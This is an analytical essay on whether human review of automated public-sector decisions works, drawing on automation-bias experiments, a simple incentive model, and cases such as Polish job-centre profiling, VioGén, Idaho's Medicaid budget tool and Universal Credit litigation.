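A reviewer who can find an error still has to look for it. In a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, students had gauges they knew were always accurate and an automated aid they knew could be wrong. The aid prompted an action that the gauges contradicted six times, and students followed it an average of 3.9 times, although they could have caught every error by reading the screen.

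*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four requirements for an effective overseer that Sterz and colleagues set out earlier. The overseer must know enough to recognise a problem and have the power to intervene. She also needs self-control, which she can lose when tired, and the motivation to do the job properly. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's statute require training and authority, but neither gives the reviewer a reason to use them.

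Reviewers can lose motivation quickly. In a workshop, Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found frustrating and ineffective. A clerk has to do this kind of work all week rather than once.

### A model of the decision to check

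The following model is an illustration and does not come from data. Suppose that a reviewer can either approve a decision straight away or investigate it first, and that she considers only what each choice means for her. She investigates when

*p*(*r* + *q*·*m*) > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the case is wrong, *r* is her reward for correcting it, *q* is the chance that someone traces a missed error back to her, *m* is the penalty if they do, and *c* is the time checking takes. *r*, *m* and *c* are measured in hours of her time, so she would work 100 extra hours to avoid a penalty of 100.

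Suppose that 5% of decisions are wrong, a check takes the reviewer half an hour, and nobody rewards her for corrections, but she faces a penalty of 100 hours if a missed error is traced to her. If the chance of tracing it is 2%, checking saves her an expected 0.05 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.1 hours, which is less than the half hour it takes, so she approves. If the chance is 20%, checking saves her an expected 1 hour, so she investigates. The expected saving equals the time spent checking when the chance is 10%.

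Overriding may also carry a penalty *k*, such as a form to fill in or an annoyed supervisor. She incurs it only if she finds an error and acts on it, so she investigates when *p*(*r* + *q*·*m* − *k*) is greater than *c*. With *q* at 20% and *k* at 12 hours, checking is worth 0.05 × (20 − 12) = 0.4 hours, which is less than *c*, so she goes back to approving. She would still correct an error she noticed, because the expected penalty for leaving it is 20 hours and the penalty for correcting it is 12. If *k* is more than 20 hours, she leaves even the errors she has noticed.

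The model assumes that a check always reveals the error. If checks reveal it only 40% of the time, the value of checking at *q* = 20% without the override penalty falls from 1 hour to 0.4, which is again too little to justify the check. Reviewers therefore have little reason to check if they cannot tell good decisions from bad ones, and no reason if they lack the authority to change anything. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions.

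Better software also weakens the incentive to investigate. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, checking is worth 0.2 hours at *q* = 20%, and the reviewer approves everything, although each remaining error harms the person affected as much as before. The inequality includes that harm only if she cares about it, in which case it is part of *r*. A reviewer who would give up more than eight hours of her own time to correct one error would investigate even if the chance of tracing a missed error to her were only 2%.

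### Polish job centres

Poland's job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It scored the answers to 24 questions, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview with a counsellor. About a third of people were put in the third profile, which shut them out of most kinds of help. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures showing that counsellors, who could change the result, did so in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew about the option but rarely used it.

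The counsellors had little time to check. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. Interviews in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes on average, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took no more than four minutes. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas names lack of time as the main reason staff accepted the computer's result.

Counsellors were unlikely to hear about errors they had missed. The profiling rules gave people no appeal against their profile, although Niklas mentions that many complained anyway under general administrative law. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices so that people could not game it. One man the researchers interviewed had not known he was about to be profiled and could not say afterwards which profile he had.

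Overriding a profile, by contrast, left a record. A counsellor who changed one had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded all changes. Staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

Typing the justification probably mattered less than what could follow from it. In the example with *q* = 20%, a justification that takes half an hour lowers the value of checking only from 1 hour to 0.975, because the reviewer writes it only in the few cases that turn out to be wrong. But if almost nobody traces missed errors and *q* is 0.2%, a reviewer who leaves a known error loses 0.2 hours on average, so half an hour of paperwork is enough to make her let it stand.

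Bonuses gave counsellors no reason to investigate either. Job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, and staff gave the scarce places on programmes to the people who looked most promising. Moving someone out of the third profile added a candidate whom the software had marked as hard to place, which would not raise the bonus and might lower it.

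Yet the counsellors used a good deal of judgment at a stage the override figure did not capture. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for instance, so some counsellors entered "too much competition" for a homeless person, and others looked for a health problem to enter. In one office, staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors did not have to justify their choice of answer, and the unemployed person could not see which one they had ticked. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), also by Niklas, describes counsellors who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, and many others who treated the computer's result as final.

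The inequality has no term for hidden changes to the software's inputs, but the same logic applies to them. If an agency makes open disagreement difficult, staff who disagree can change what goes into the software and leave no sign that they did. The agency then does not learn where the software fails, and the person affected may be better or worse off depending on who interviewed them.

### Reasons for saying no, but not for saying yes

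The Polish rule has a British counterpart. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends action on people facing removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it under freedom of information law. By the group's account, reported in 2024, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but do not have to explain why they accept one.

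Requiring officials to give written reasons for overrides shows developers where the software goes wrong, and it may discourage arbitrary overrides like those that widened the racial gap in Kentucky bail decisions. But it discourages good overrides too, and it produces no evidence about approvals, which is where the missed errors are. An auditor who reads the file can test an official's reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but can't tell whether an official who accepted one thought about it first.

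How strongly the Home Office rule affects officials is unknown. Measuring the effect would require figures on how often officials reject recommendations and how often those rejections are correct.

### Police and prisons in Spain

The reviewer has more at stake in VioGén, the Spanish police's system for domestic violence cases. It calculates a woman's risk of further violence, and the protection she gets depends on the score. Officers may raise the score if they see a greater danger. They keep the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an audit that the Spanish foundation Eticas had to do without access to the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% to a 2014 study, so it may not describe what officers do now.

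An override rate of 5% is almost nine times the Polish rate. This roughly fits the model, since a woman's death after a low score is much more likely to come to light than a wrong profile at a job centre. But it is weak support, because VioGén may have been wrong more often. A better test keeps the software the same and varies how hard it is to check. An audit quoted in the AI Incident Database found that officers raised the score less often when they felt overworked. Overwork does not make the software more accurate, so the drop suggests that more errors go uncorrected when checking is harder. The auditors warn that their sample was not representative.

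Less dramatic errors are harder to trace. Only 35% of the women in the Eticas audit knew their risk score, and those who did not know it could not dispute it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, told Australia's ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it and that it reduces the biases of individual professionals. He may be right, but the 95% agreement figure is compatible with both his view and his critics'.

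### What an override rate can and cannot show

The same override rate can leave very different error rates. Suppose reviewers override 5% of a system's results. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and every override is correct, no errors remain. If the system is wrong 30% of the time and only three in five overrides are correct, reviewers miss errors in 27% of all cases and introduce errors in another 2%, so the final error rate is 29%.

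Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of a system's errors that reviewers correct is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If the Polish software was wrong in 10% of cases, the counsellors' open overrides corrected at most 5.8% of its errors. If it was wrong in only 0.5% of cases, they could have corrected them all.

Nobody seems to have measured the Polish error rate, but there is good reason to think it was high. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. The low override rate in Poland is damning only because of this evidence about the software.

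The same caution applies to RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff make the final assessment, which seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza writes in a research summary that he found the tool about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. If the staff and the tool are both usually right, they will usually agree, even if every member of staff has read the file carefully.

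Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence* cites an official study that included 410 prisoners whom the tool had assessed and who were allowed out temporarily in 2010. Of those rated at high or medium risk of a violent offence, 42.7% did not reoffend. This is not an error rate, though it looks unfavourable to RisCanvi, because a medium rating never meant that the prisoner would certainly offend. Comparing the staff's judgments with the tool's ratings in cases where they disagreed would be more useful, but it would still leave out prisoners who were not allowed out and so had no chance to show whether the judgment about them was right.

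*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the AI Act's requirement of human oversight is ineffective in practice. Reviewers' high rate of agreement with the systems is not enough to support that conclusion, and the Act's oversight duties are not yet in force. The authorities in the Spanish cases have not published the figures that would settle whether human oversight works.

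### Who asks the questions, and about what

Making people answer for their decisions should raise *q*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some students expected to answer to the researcher for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than students who expected no questions.

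Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers both pilots and students, reports that participants who considered themselves answerable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

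The researchers did not assign the sense of duty at random, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, so we can't conclude that a sense of duty works where supervision fails. Pilots also arrive with years of training in responsibility for passengers' lives, so their *r* in the model was already high, and a researcher's promise of an interview may have added little.

Shah and Bliss tested accountability with a less reliable aid in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants with the less reliable software made more errors, but accountability removed the difference. The result is encouraging for public offices with poor software, although the sample was small and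 people have many chances to notice errors when software is wrong 40% of the time.

The person asking the questions was usually in the room. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that a researcher who poses as an authority figure puts social pressure on participants, and that most workers do not have a superior beside them all day. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. Expecting an interview changed how players shared resources and changed the separate scores of player and partner. It did not significantly change their combined score or the players' ratings of how ready they were to justify their decisions.

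Research on accountability between people suggests why holding reviewers accountable may work poorly in an office. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the views of the person they will answer to. If they know those views, they can agree without thinking the matter through. A benefits clerk generally knows her superiors' views, because they bought the software and an unexplained fall in its use would look bad for them. More pressure from them could make her approve more often.

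*When employees are held accountable for AI-generated decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports a similar finding from a field study in banks, recruitment firms and biotechnology companies. Employees rarely passed on an AI's output unchanged. They reinterpreted, reshaped and sometimes hid it to protect their credibility. How they did this depended largely on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince. Accountability made these employees do more work on the output, but some of that work went into presentation.

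It is also unclear how long any effect lasts. Most of the experiments Wilkins reviewed were short. Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. An agency that measures its reviewers' behaviour a month after introducing a new system may get very different results from one that waits two years.

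### The moral crumple zone

People can also be held accountable for results they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

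One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. They made mistakes while working with the information the designers had given them, and early accounts blamed the accident on human error.

The Polish counsellor fits both this description and Green's complaint that oversight laws shift blame to front-line staff. She formally made the final decision on every profile, but she had about five minutes and a list of answers that did not fit, and the ministry kept the formula secret until a court ordered its release.

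The threat of blame gives such a person a reason to investigate if she is able to look into the case and has time for it, because it raises *q*·*m*. Otherwise, her safest choice is whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which is usually to follow the system. The EDPS warns that operators may not dare to override a recommendation because it could later turn out to have been right. An official who follows a bad score can put part of the blame on the software, but she has no such excuse if she overrides a good one.

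Defensive behaviour can also make decisions more lenient. Albright found that a lenient recommendation made Kentucky judges about 50% more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the defendant goes on to offend. If so, the recommendation made them more willing to release people they would otherwise have detained out of caution.

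Following an algorithm's recommendation may protect officials from blame less than they imagine. In survey experiments, Americans read about a judge who released a drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge at least as much when an algorithm had recommended release as when the judge had decided alone. Some seem to have thought that a judge who relies on an algorithm is neglecting the job. However, a clerk has more to fear from her supervisor than from the public, and the experiments did not test how supervisors assign blame.

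Penalising the reviewer also gives the organisation that chose the software less reason to pay for better software or more time per case, neither of which the reviewer can provide.

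## What can courts and administrative law correct when no specific rule exists?

People who sue over an automated decision usually sue the agency that chose the software, not the clerk who approved the result. They don't need a law about algorithms to do so, because courts have long imposed duties on public bodies that make decisions about people. Those duties are the same whether the agency relies on a nurse, a printed table or a computer program.

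### Duties that apply to any tool

An agency that wants to cut someone's benefit generally has to tell her in time for her to respond (notice) and let her put her side, in writing or in person (a hearing). It should give reasons specific enough for her to answer, and it must rely on evidence relevant to the legal test for the benefit. The decision must also be rational, but this test is lenient, and judges uphold many decisions they think unwise. These requirements vary by country. English judges, for example, recognise no general duty to give reasons but require them in many kinds of case.

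Officials must also keep an open mind where the legislature has given them discretion. They may follow a policy, but they may not refuse to listen to someone whose case it does not fit. The House of Lords applied this principle to government grants in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971). Lawyers call a breach of this duty "fettering" discretion. Software that fixes a figure no official may change seems clearly to breach it, unless the agency has lawfully changed its rules so that the formula decides, because its officials then have no discretion left to fetter. Arkansas tried this in 2016, when it took away its nurses' discretion over home care hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

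An American agency that adopts or changes a general rule normally has to publish a proposal first and consider the public's comments. Administrative law therefore gives people two chances to object, once when the agency makes the rule and again when it applies the rule to them.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that automation undermines both public rulemaking and fair hearings in individual cases. Programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, so they make new policy that nobody outside the agency has seen or commented on. The person affected then gets a notice that does not explain the result, and the hearing officer tends to assume the computer is right. Citron proposed replacing part of the contest between two sides with an inquisitorial model of quality control, in which officials themselves look for errors in the system.

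Her concern about rulemaking applies even more to newer software. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions an American state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, nobody wrote down the rules as the system applies them, and a claimant has no text to compare with the statute.

### The Mathews test, step by step

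The U.S. Constitution forbids the state to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes benefits that a person already receives and a teacher's job during her contract. To decide how much procedure the state owes, courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure together with the probable value of more procedure, and the government's interest, including the cost.

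Judges weigh these factors without putting numbers on them, but a simple inequality shows the logic. Let *V* be what a person loses through a wrong decision, *Δ* the fall in the probability of error that an extra procedure would bring, and *B* its cost per case. The procedure is worth requiring if

*V*·*Δ* > *B*

Suppose an agency's software cuts people's home care by $8,000 a year, and 15% of the cuts are wrong. A letter explaining each cut would let people reverse a third of the wrong ones, so *Δ* is 5 percentage points and the letter is worth $400 per case. If the letter costs $20 to prepare, the agency must send it. A full hearing before each cut might prevent another third of the errors, worth another $400 per case, but the agency can refuse if each hearing costs $1,500.

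George Eldridge lost his case for a similar reason. He wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability payments. The government already offered one afterwards, and the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains that a claimant who won it received full back payment. *V* was therefore the hardship of waiting, not the whole benefit. The case for procedure before an automated cut to home care is stronger, because an agency can repay money but cannot retroactively provide the help someone needed to get out of bed.

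Citron objects that the test works badly for software, because finding out how a system works has a high fixed cost while the benefit adds up over many cases. Suppose the investigation costs $400,000. It is worth at most 15% of $8,000, or $1,200, for one claimant in the example above, but up to $4.3 million for 3,600 people in the same programme.

The Supreme Court said in *Mathews* that the risk of error should be judged over the general run of cases, which weakens the objection because a court can count all 3,600. In practice, though, a claimant who sues alone seldom has evidence about other people's results, or a lawyer who will spend years obtaining it. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, spreads the fixed cost.

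### Idaho's disability budgets

The fullest application of the test to software is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action over Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home. An assessor visits, records the person's needs and enters them in a form. Software then turns each answer into a dollar amount. For one plaintiff, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and adjusted the total for her other answers.

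Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho examined how the state had built this tool. The state began with 3,512 participant records but could use only 733, about 21%, according to the court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The court's figure of 66% lost seems to leave out the records the state threw away at the start. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The state argued that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested many unknown ones, and a state analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

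Idaho estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of participants too little. The state knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year but had not done it, and it had never counted the inadequate budgets. Staff used to reconsider the tool's figures on request, until the state abolished that review while keeping the tool. They increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, which means that human review was finding many errors. The tool's overall error rate may have been different, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

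The remaining option was an appeal to one of two managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the agency had defined the phrase. Winmill accepted that a cut affected a substantial private interest and found a high risk of error because nobody knew the standard. He also reasoned that written standards would partly offset their own cost by shortening hearings. He concluded that due process required the state to write them.

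He applied the same test to the assessor's scoring booklet. Assessors copied scores by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could move a budget by thousands of dollars. The state would not allow the booklet as evidence at hearings because its publisher feared losing sales if people copied it. Without the booklet, participants could not prove a scoring error. The publisher's interest was real, but the court could protect it by limiting disclosure to the relevant pages and forbidding wider use, so the ban failed the test.

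An appeal also takes skills that many of these participants lack, and 859 of them had neither a guardian nor a close relative at home. When a lawyer asked how the agency made sure appeals were filed for people without help, a manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." Winmill ordered the state to obtain a commitment from a competent helper before confirming any cut. He also held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of property arbitrarily. Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, he told the state to draw up a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers.

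Sixteen people brought the case for a class of about 3,600. An earlier order in the same lawsuit had already stopped the cuts for the whole class. *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014), a statement from the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs, estimated the restored assistance at $16 million.

### Winning on procedure and keeping the formula

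The Arkansas home care cases gave the plaintiffs less, because the rulings were about notice. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not adequately told people how it now set their hours of care. The decision covered more than 7,000 people, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs. In a separate state case that reached the Arkansas Supreme Court in 2017, the plaintiffs alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

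In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, made the ban on the algorithm permanent until the Arkansas Department of Human Services adopted it by the proper process. He did so because the department's public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change, according to its page *Court Ordered Information*. The department then passed an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm, and Griffen held it in contempt for "willful defiance". The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt ruling by five votes to two because the department had done what his order required, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

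The Supreme Court's reasoning is hard to fault. An order to adopt an algorithm properly still permits the agency to adopt it with its errors. The ban also caused problems for people who needed care. With the algorithm stopped and no replacement ready, the state had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments. Later cuts in the same programme led to another lawsuit, which the state settled for $460,000 and a promise of changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

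A case about teachers in Houston shows the gap between procedure and accuracy most clearly, because one judge ruled on both. The school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compares the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS kept the code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores.

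Teachers could not check their scores either. The plaintiffs' expert failed to reproduce the scores even with far more access than any teacher had. Each score also depended on all the others, so a correction for one teacher could change everyone's rating, and the district had told staff that, because of the expense, it would not rerun the analysis for one person. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on a 1982 case in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples. The controllers had a right to test the evidence themselves, and the judge held that the teachers did too.

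The teachers lost their argument that the scores were inaccurate. They said the scores were volatile and biased against those who taught certain kinds of class. The judge was willing to assume that they were right, but wrote that the constitution "allows governments to use blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". One of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, and that was enough to make them rational.

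The judge had only refused to dismiss the procedural claim, and the two sides settled before a trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the parent union, said the settlement in practice ended the use of the scores to fire teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. A procedural right can therefore remove a bad system if the system's owner cannot or will not explain it. If SAS had opened its code, the district could have kept firing teachers based on the same crude scores.

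### When the software's result is itself unlawful

Claimants sometimes win on substance. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, falls as earnings rise, and the computer counts the wages that arrive within each monthly assessment period. For example, a woman's period might run from the 28th to the 27th, and her employer might pay her on the 28th. When 28 June is a Sunday, her wages arrive on Friday 26 June. The period that began on 28 May then contains two paydays, and the next one contains none.

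The month with no wages does not make up for the month with two paydays. Some claimants have a work allowance, an amount they can earn each month before the benefit starts to fall, which by 2020 was £292 for those who received help with housing costs. They get only one allowance in a month with two paydays, and they cannot use it in a month with no wages. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers challenged the rule. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, traces the problem to the design of the computer system, which could not detect that a payday had merely moved.

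In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the department's method of treating earnings under Universal Credit was irrational. The government had said that it could not modify the program, but Lady Justice Rose did not accept this, according to Scottish Housing News' *Court of Appeal finds DWP's treatment of earnings under Universal Credit irrational*. In a passage quoted by The Independent, she wrote that the threshold for irrationality was "very high, but it is not insuperable", and this was one of the rare cases that met it.

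The facts were unusually favourable because the error was visible on a calendar, it affected an identifiable group, and fixing it would not have disturbed the rest of the system. A month later, a High Court judge applied similar reasoning to people paid every four weeks, whom the software credited with only 28 days' earnings in 11 of 12 periods. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2021. Irrationality is therefore a poor ground for challenging a system that is crude but has some general logic.

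The *Johnson* declaration also did not automatically correct past cases. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a claimant was still challenging four decisions from 2020, two of them made after the Court of Appeal's judgment. The Upper Tribunal set all four aside and told the government to remake them lawfully.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declared that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect. SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined tax, benefit, housing and other records to pick out people for fraud investigations, and the state kept its risk model secret. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because outsiders could not verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The claimants, mostly campaign groups, did not have to prove that SyRI had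 wrongly flagged a particular person, which the secrecy would have made almost impossible.

In Michigan, people wrongly accused of unemployment fraud eventually received money after suing the state. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and find them guilty without staff involvement. The system flagged mismatches between records as suspicious and sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped using. Failing to respond counted against them, and the penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of these findings, 93% were wrong. The agency had seized wages and tax refunds before people had a fair chance to respond, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court let them seek damages under the state constitution's due process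 clause. The state later settled for $20 million.

Damages matter because a declaration that an agency acted unlawfully costs it little. If the agency has to pay for wrongful seizures, testing the software beforehand is cheaper. The Michigan court allowed damages about seven years after the agency had stopped letting MiDAS decide cases alone.

### Decisions that courts cannot reach

Due process binds the state. A private school in Houston could have dismissed teachers over the same secret scores without violating the constitution, and so could any other company. People whom an employer, lender or private insurer has treated badly must rely on their contract or on laws about discrimination and consumer protection, where these apply. (Patients have brought contract suits against insurers, for example.)

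Even against the state, a claimant needs a protected interest. When Tennessee teachers sued over bonuses they had lost because of similar software, a federal court ruled against them, partly on the ground that they had no property right in a bonus. An agency can also argue that a secret score was only one factor among several. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted such an argument about the COMPAS risk score in *Loomis*. The Houston judge rejected it because the district's own targets made it hard to believe that a hearing officer could ignore the score.

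In Australia, a taxpayer lost his case because the court found that the tax office had made no decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked the office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template, and the system produced a letter that agreed to accept A$839,115, "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January 2015. The officer never read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed most of the remaining interest.

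In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally needs both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was such an act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its officer had meant something else, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines make so many decisions. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

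Article 22 of the GDPR is meant to cover cases like a letter that no human has thought about, but in *Pintarich* that lack of human thought left the taxpayer with nothing he could enforce. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether traditional doctrines still suit such cases. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" so that people can challenge automated decisions in court.

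The danger may be smaller than those discussions suggest. The majority called the facts unusual and accepted that its definition might not fit every issue. Pintarich was also trying to hold the state to a favourable letter. Someone challenging an automated cut could use the same reasoning against the agency, because if nobody decided to reduce her benefit, it is hard to see what entitled the agency to pay her less. Legislatures can also remove the doubt, though that means adopting a specific rule on automated decisions. An Australian statute on business names, for example, already provides that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own.

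### Thirteen years in Idaho

The Idaho plaintiffs sued in January 2012 and won in 2016. In a settlement, the state agreed to replace the budget tool, with a target date of 2019. It missed that target and the court's later deadline of June 2022. There was still no new tool in March 2025, when Judge Winmill ruled on a request to hold the state in contempt.

Secrecy caused much of the delay. The state had chosen a new assessment, the SIS-A, after consulting a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers. Its publisher then refused to let participants see the user's manual. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. The Houston judge had said that the remedy for an unconstitutional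 secret algorithm was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. That works when an agency can do without the tool, as a school district can, but Idaho still needs some way to set budgets.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) found the state in contempt for putting off the change to a new assessment during the pandemic without looking for more funding or asking the court for more time. Federal funding rules would have required Idaho to run the old and new assessments side by side. The court did not blame the state for choosing the SIS-A, since nobody had foreseen the problem with it. Winmill called the contempt question close and ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He refused to rewrite the interim rules because he thought doing so would delay the new tool further. He wrote that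 he had learned over 13 years on the case that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" of this kind.

The lawsuit has protected thousands of people for more than a decade. A reviewer working through files one by one could not have done that, especially in an agency that had abolished her job. While the work continues, each participant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, and the state trains and pays people to help with appeals. Participants can also copy their full assessment, including the scoring booklet, under the terms summarised in the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

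A frozen budget can still be wrong, because it doesn't change with a person's needs. Some people probably receive more than they require, and others have to prove a health or safety need to get more. The old tool still calculates the starting budget for people who joined the programme recently and have no older budget to fall back on. The settlement also leaves the legislature free to save money elsewhere. A 2026 bill proposed cutting $21.8 million from the rates that Idaho pays providers of one kind of home support, News From The States reported. If fewer providers will work for what the state pays, a person's budget is less useful.

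### Canada's rules for its own departments

Courts intervene after a system has harmed someone, and they judge it by duties that suited human officials. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that attempts to make software comply with due process miss a structural problem. Legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies are supposed to respond expertly and flexibly to events. An agency that hands its work to software it does not understand weakens the reason for that delegation. On that view, an agency's plan to automate a decision should be questioned before the agency carries it out.

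Canada's federal government requires its departments to ask that question under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an administrative instruction from the centre of government rather than an act of parliament. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

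Before it builds a system, a department has to complete an impact assessment and publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and level IV covers those with very serious and irreversible effects. The software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human has to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department must also notify people in advance and give them a way to challenge the result. According to the law firm Osler, other duties that can depend on the level include expert peer review, staff training and backup plans. A level IV system also needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government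 spending and administration, according to the Government of Canada's draft checklist *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*

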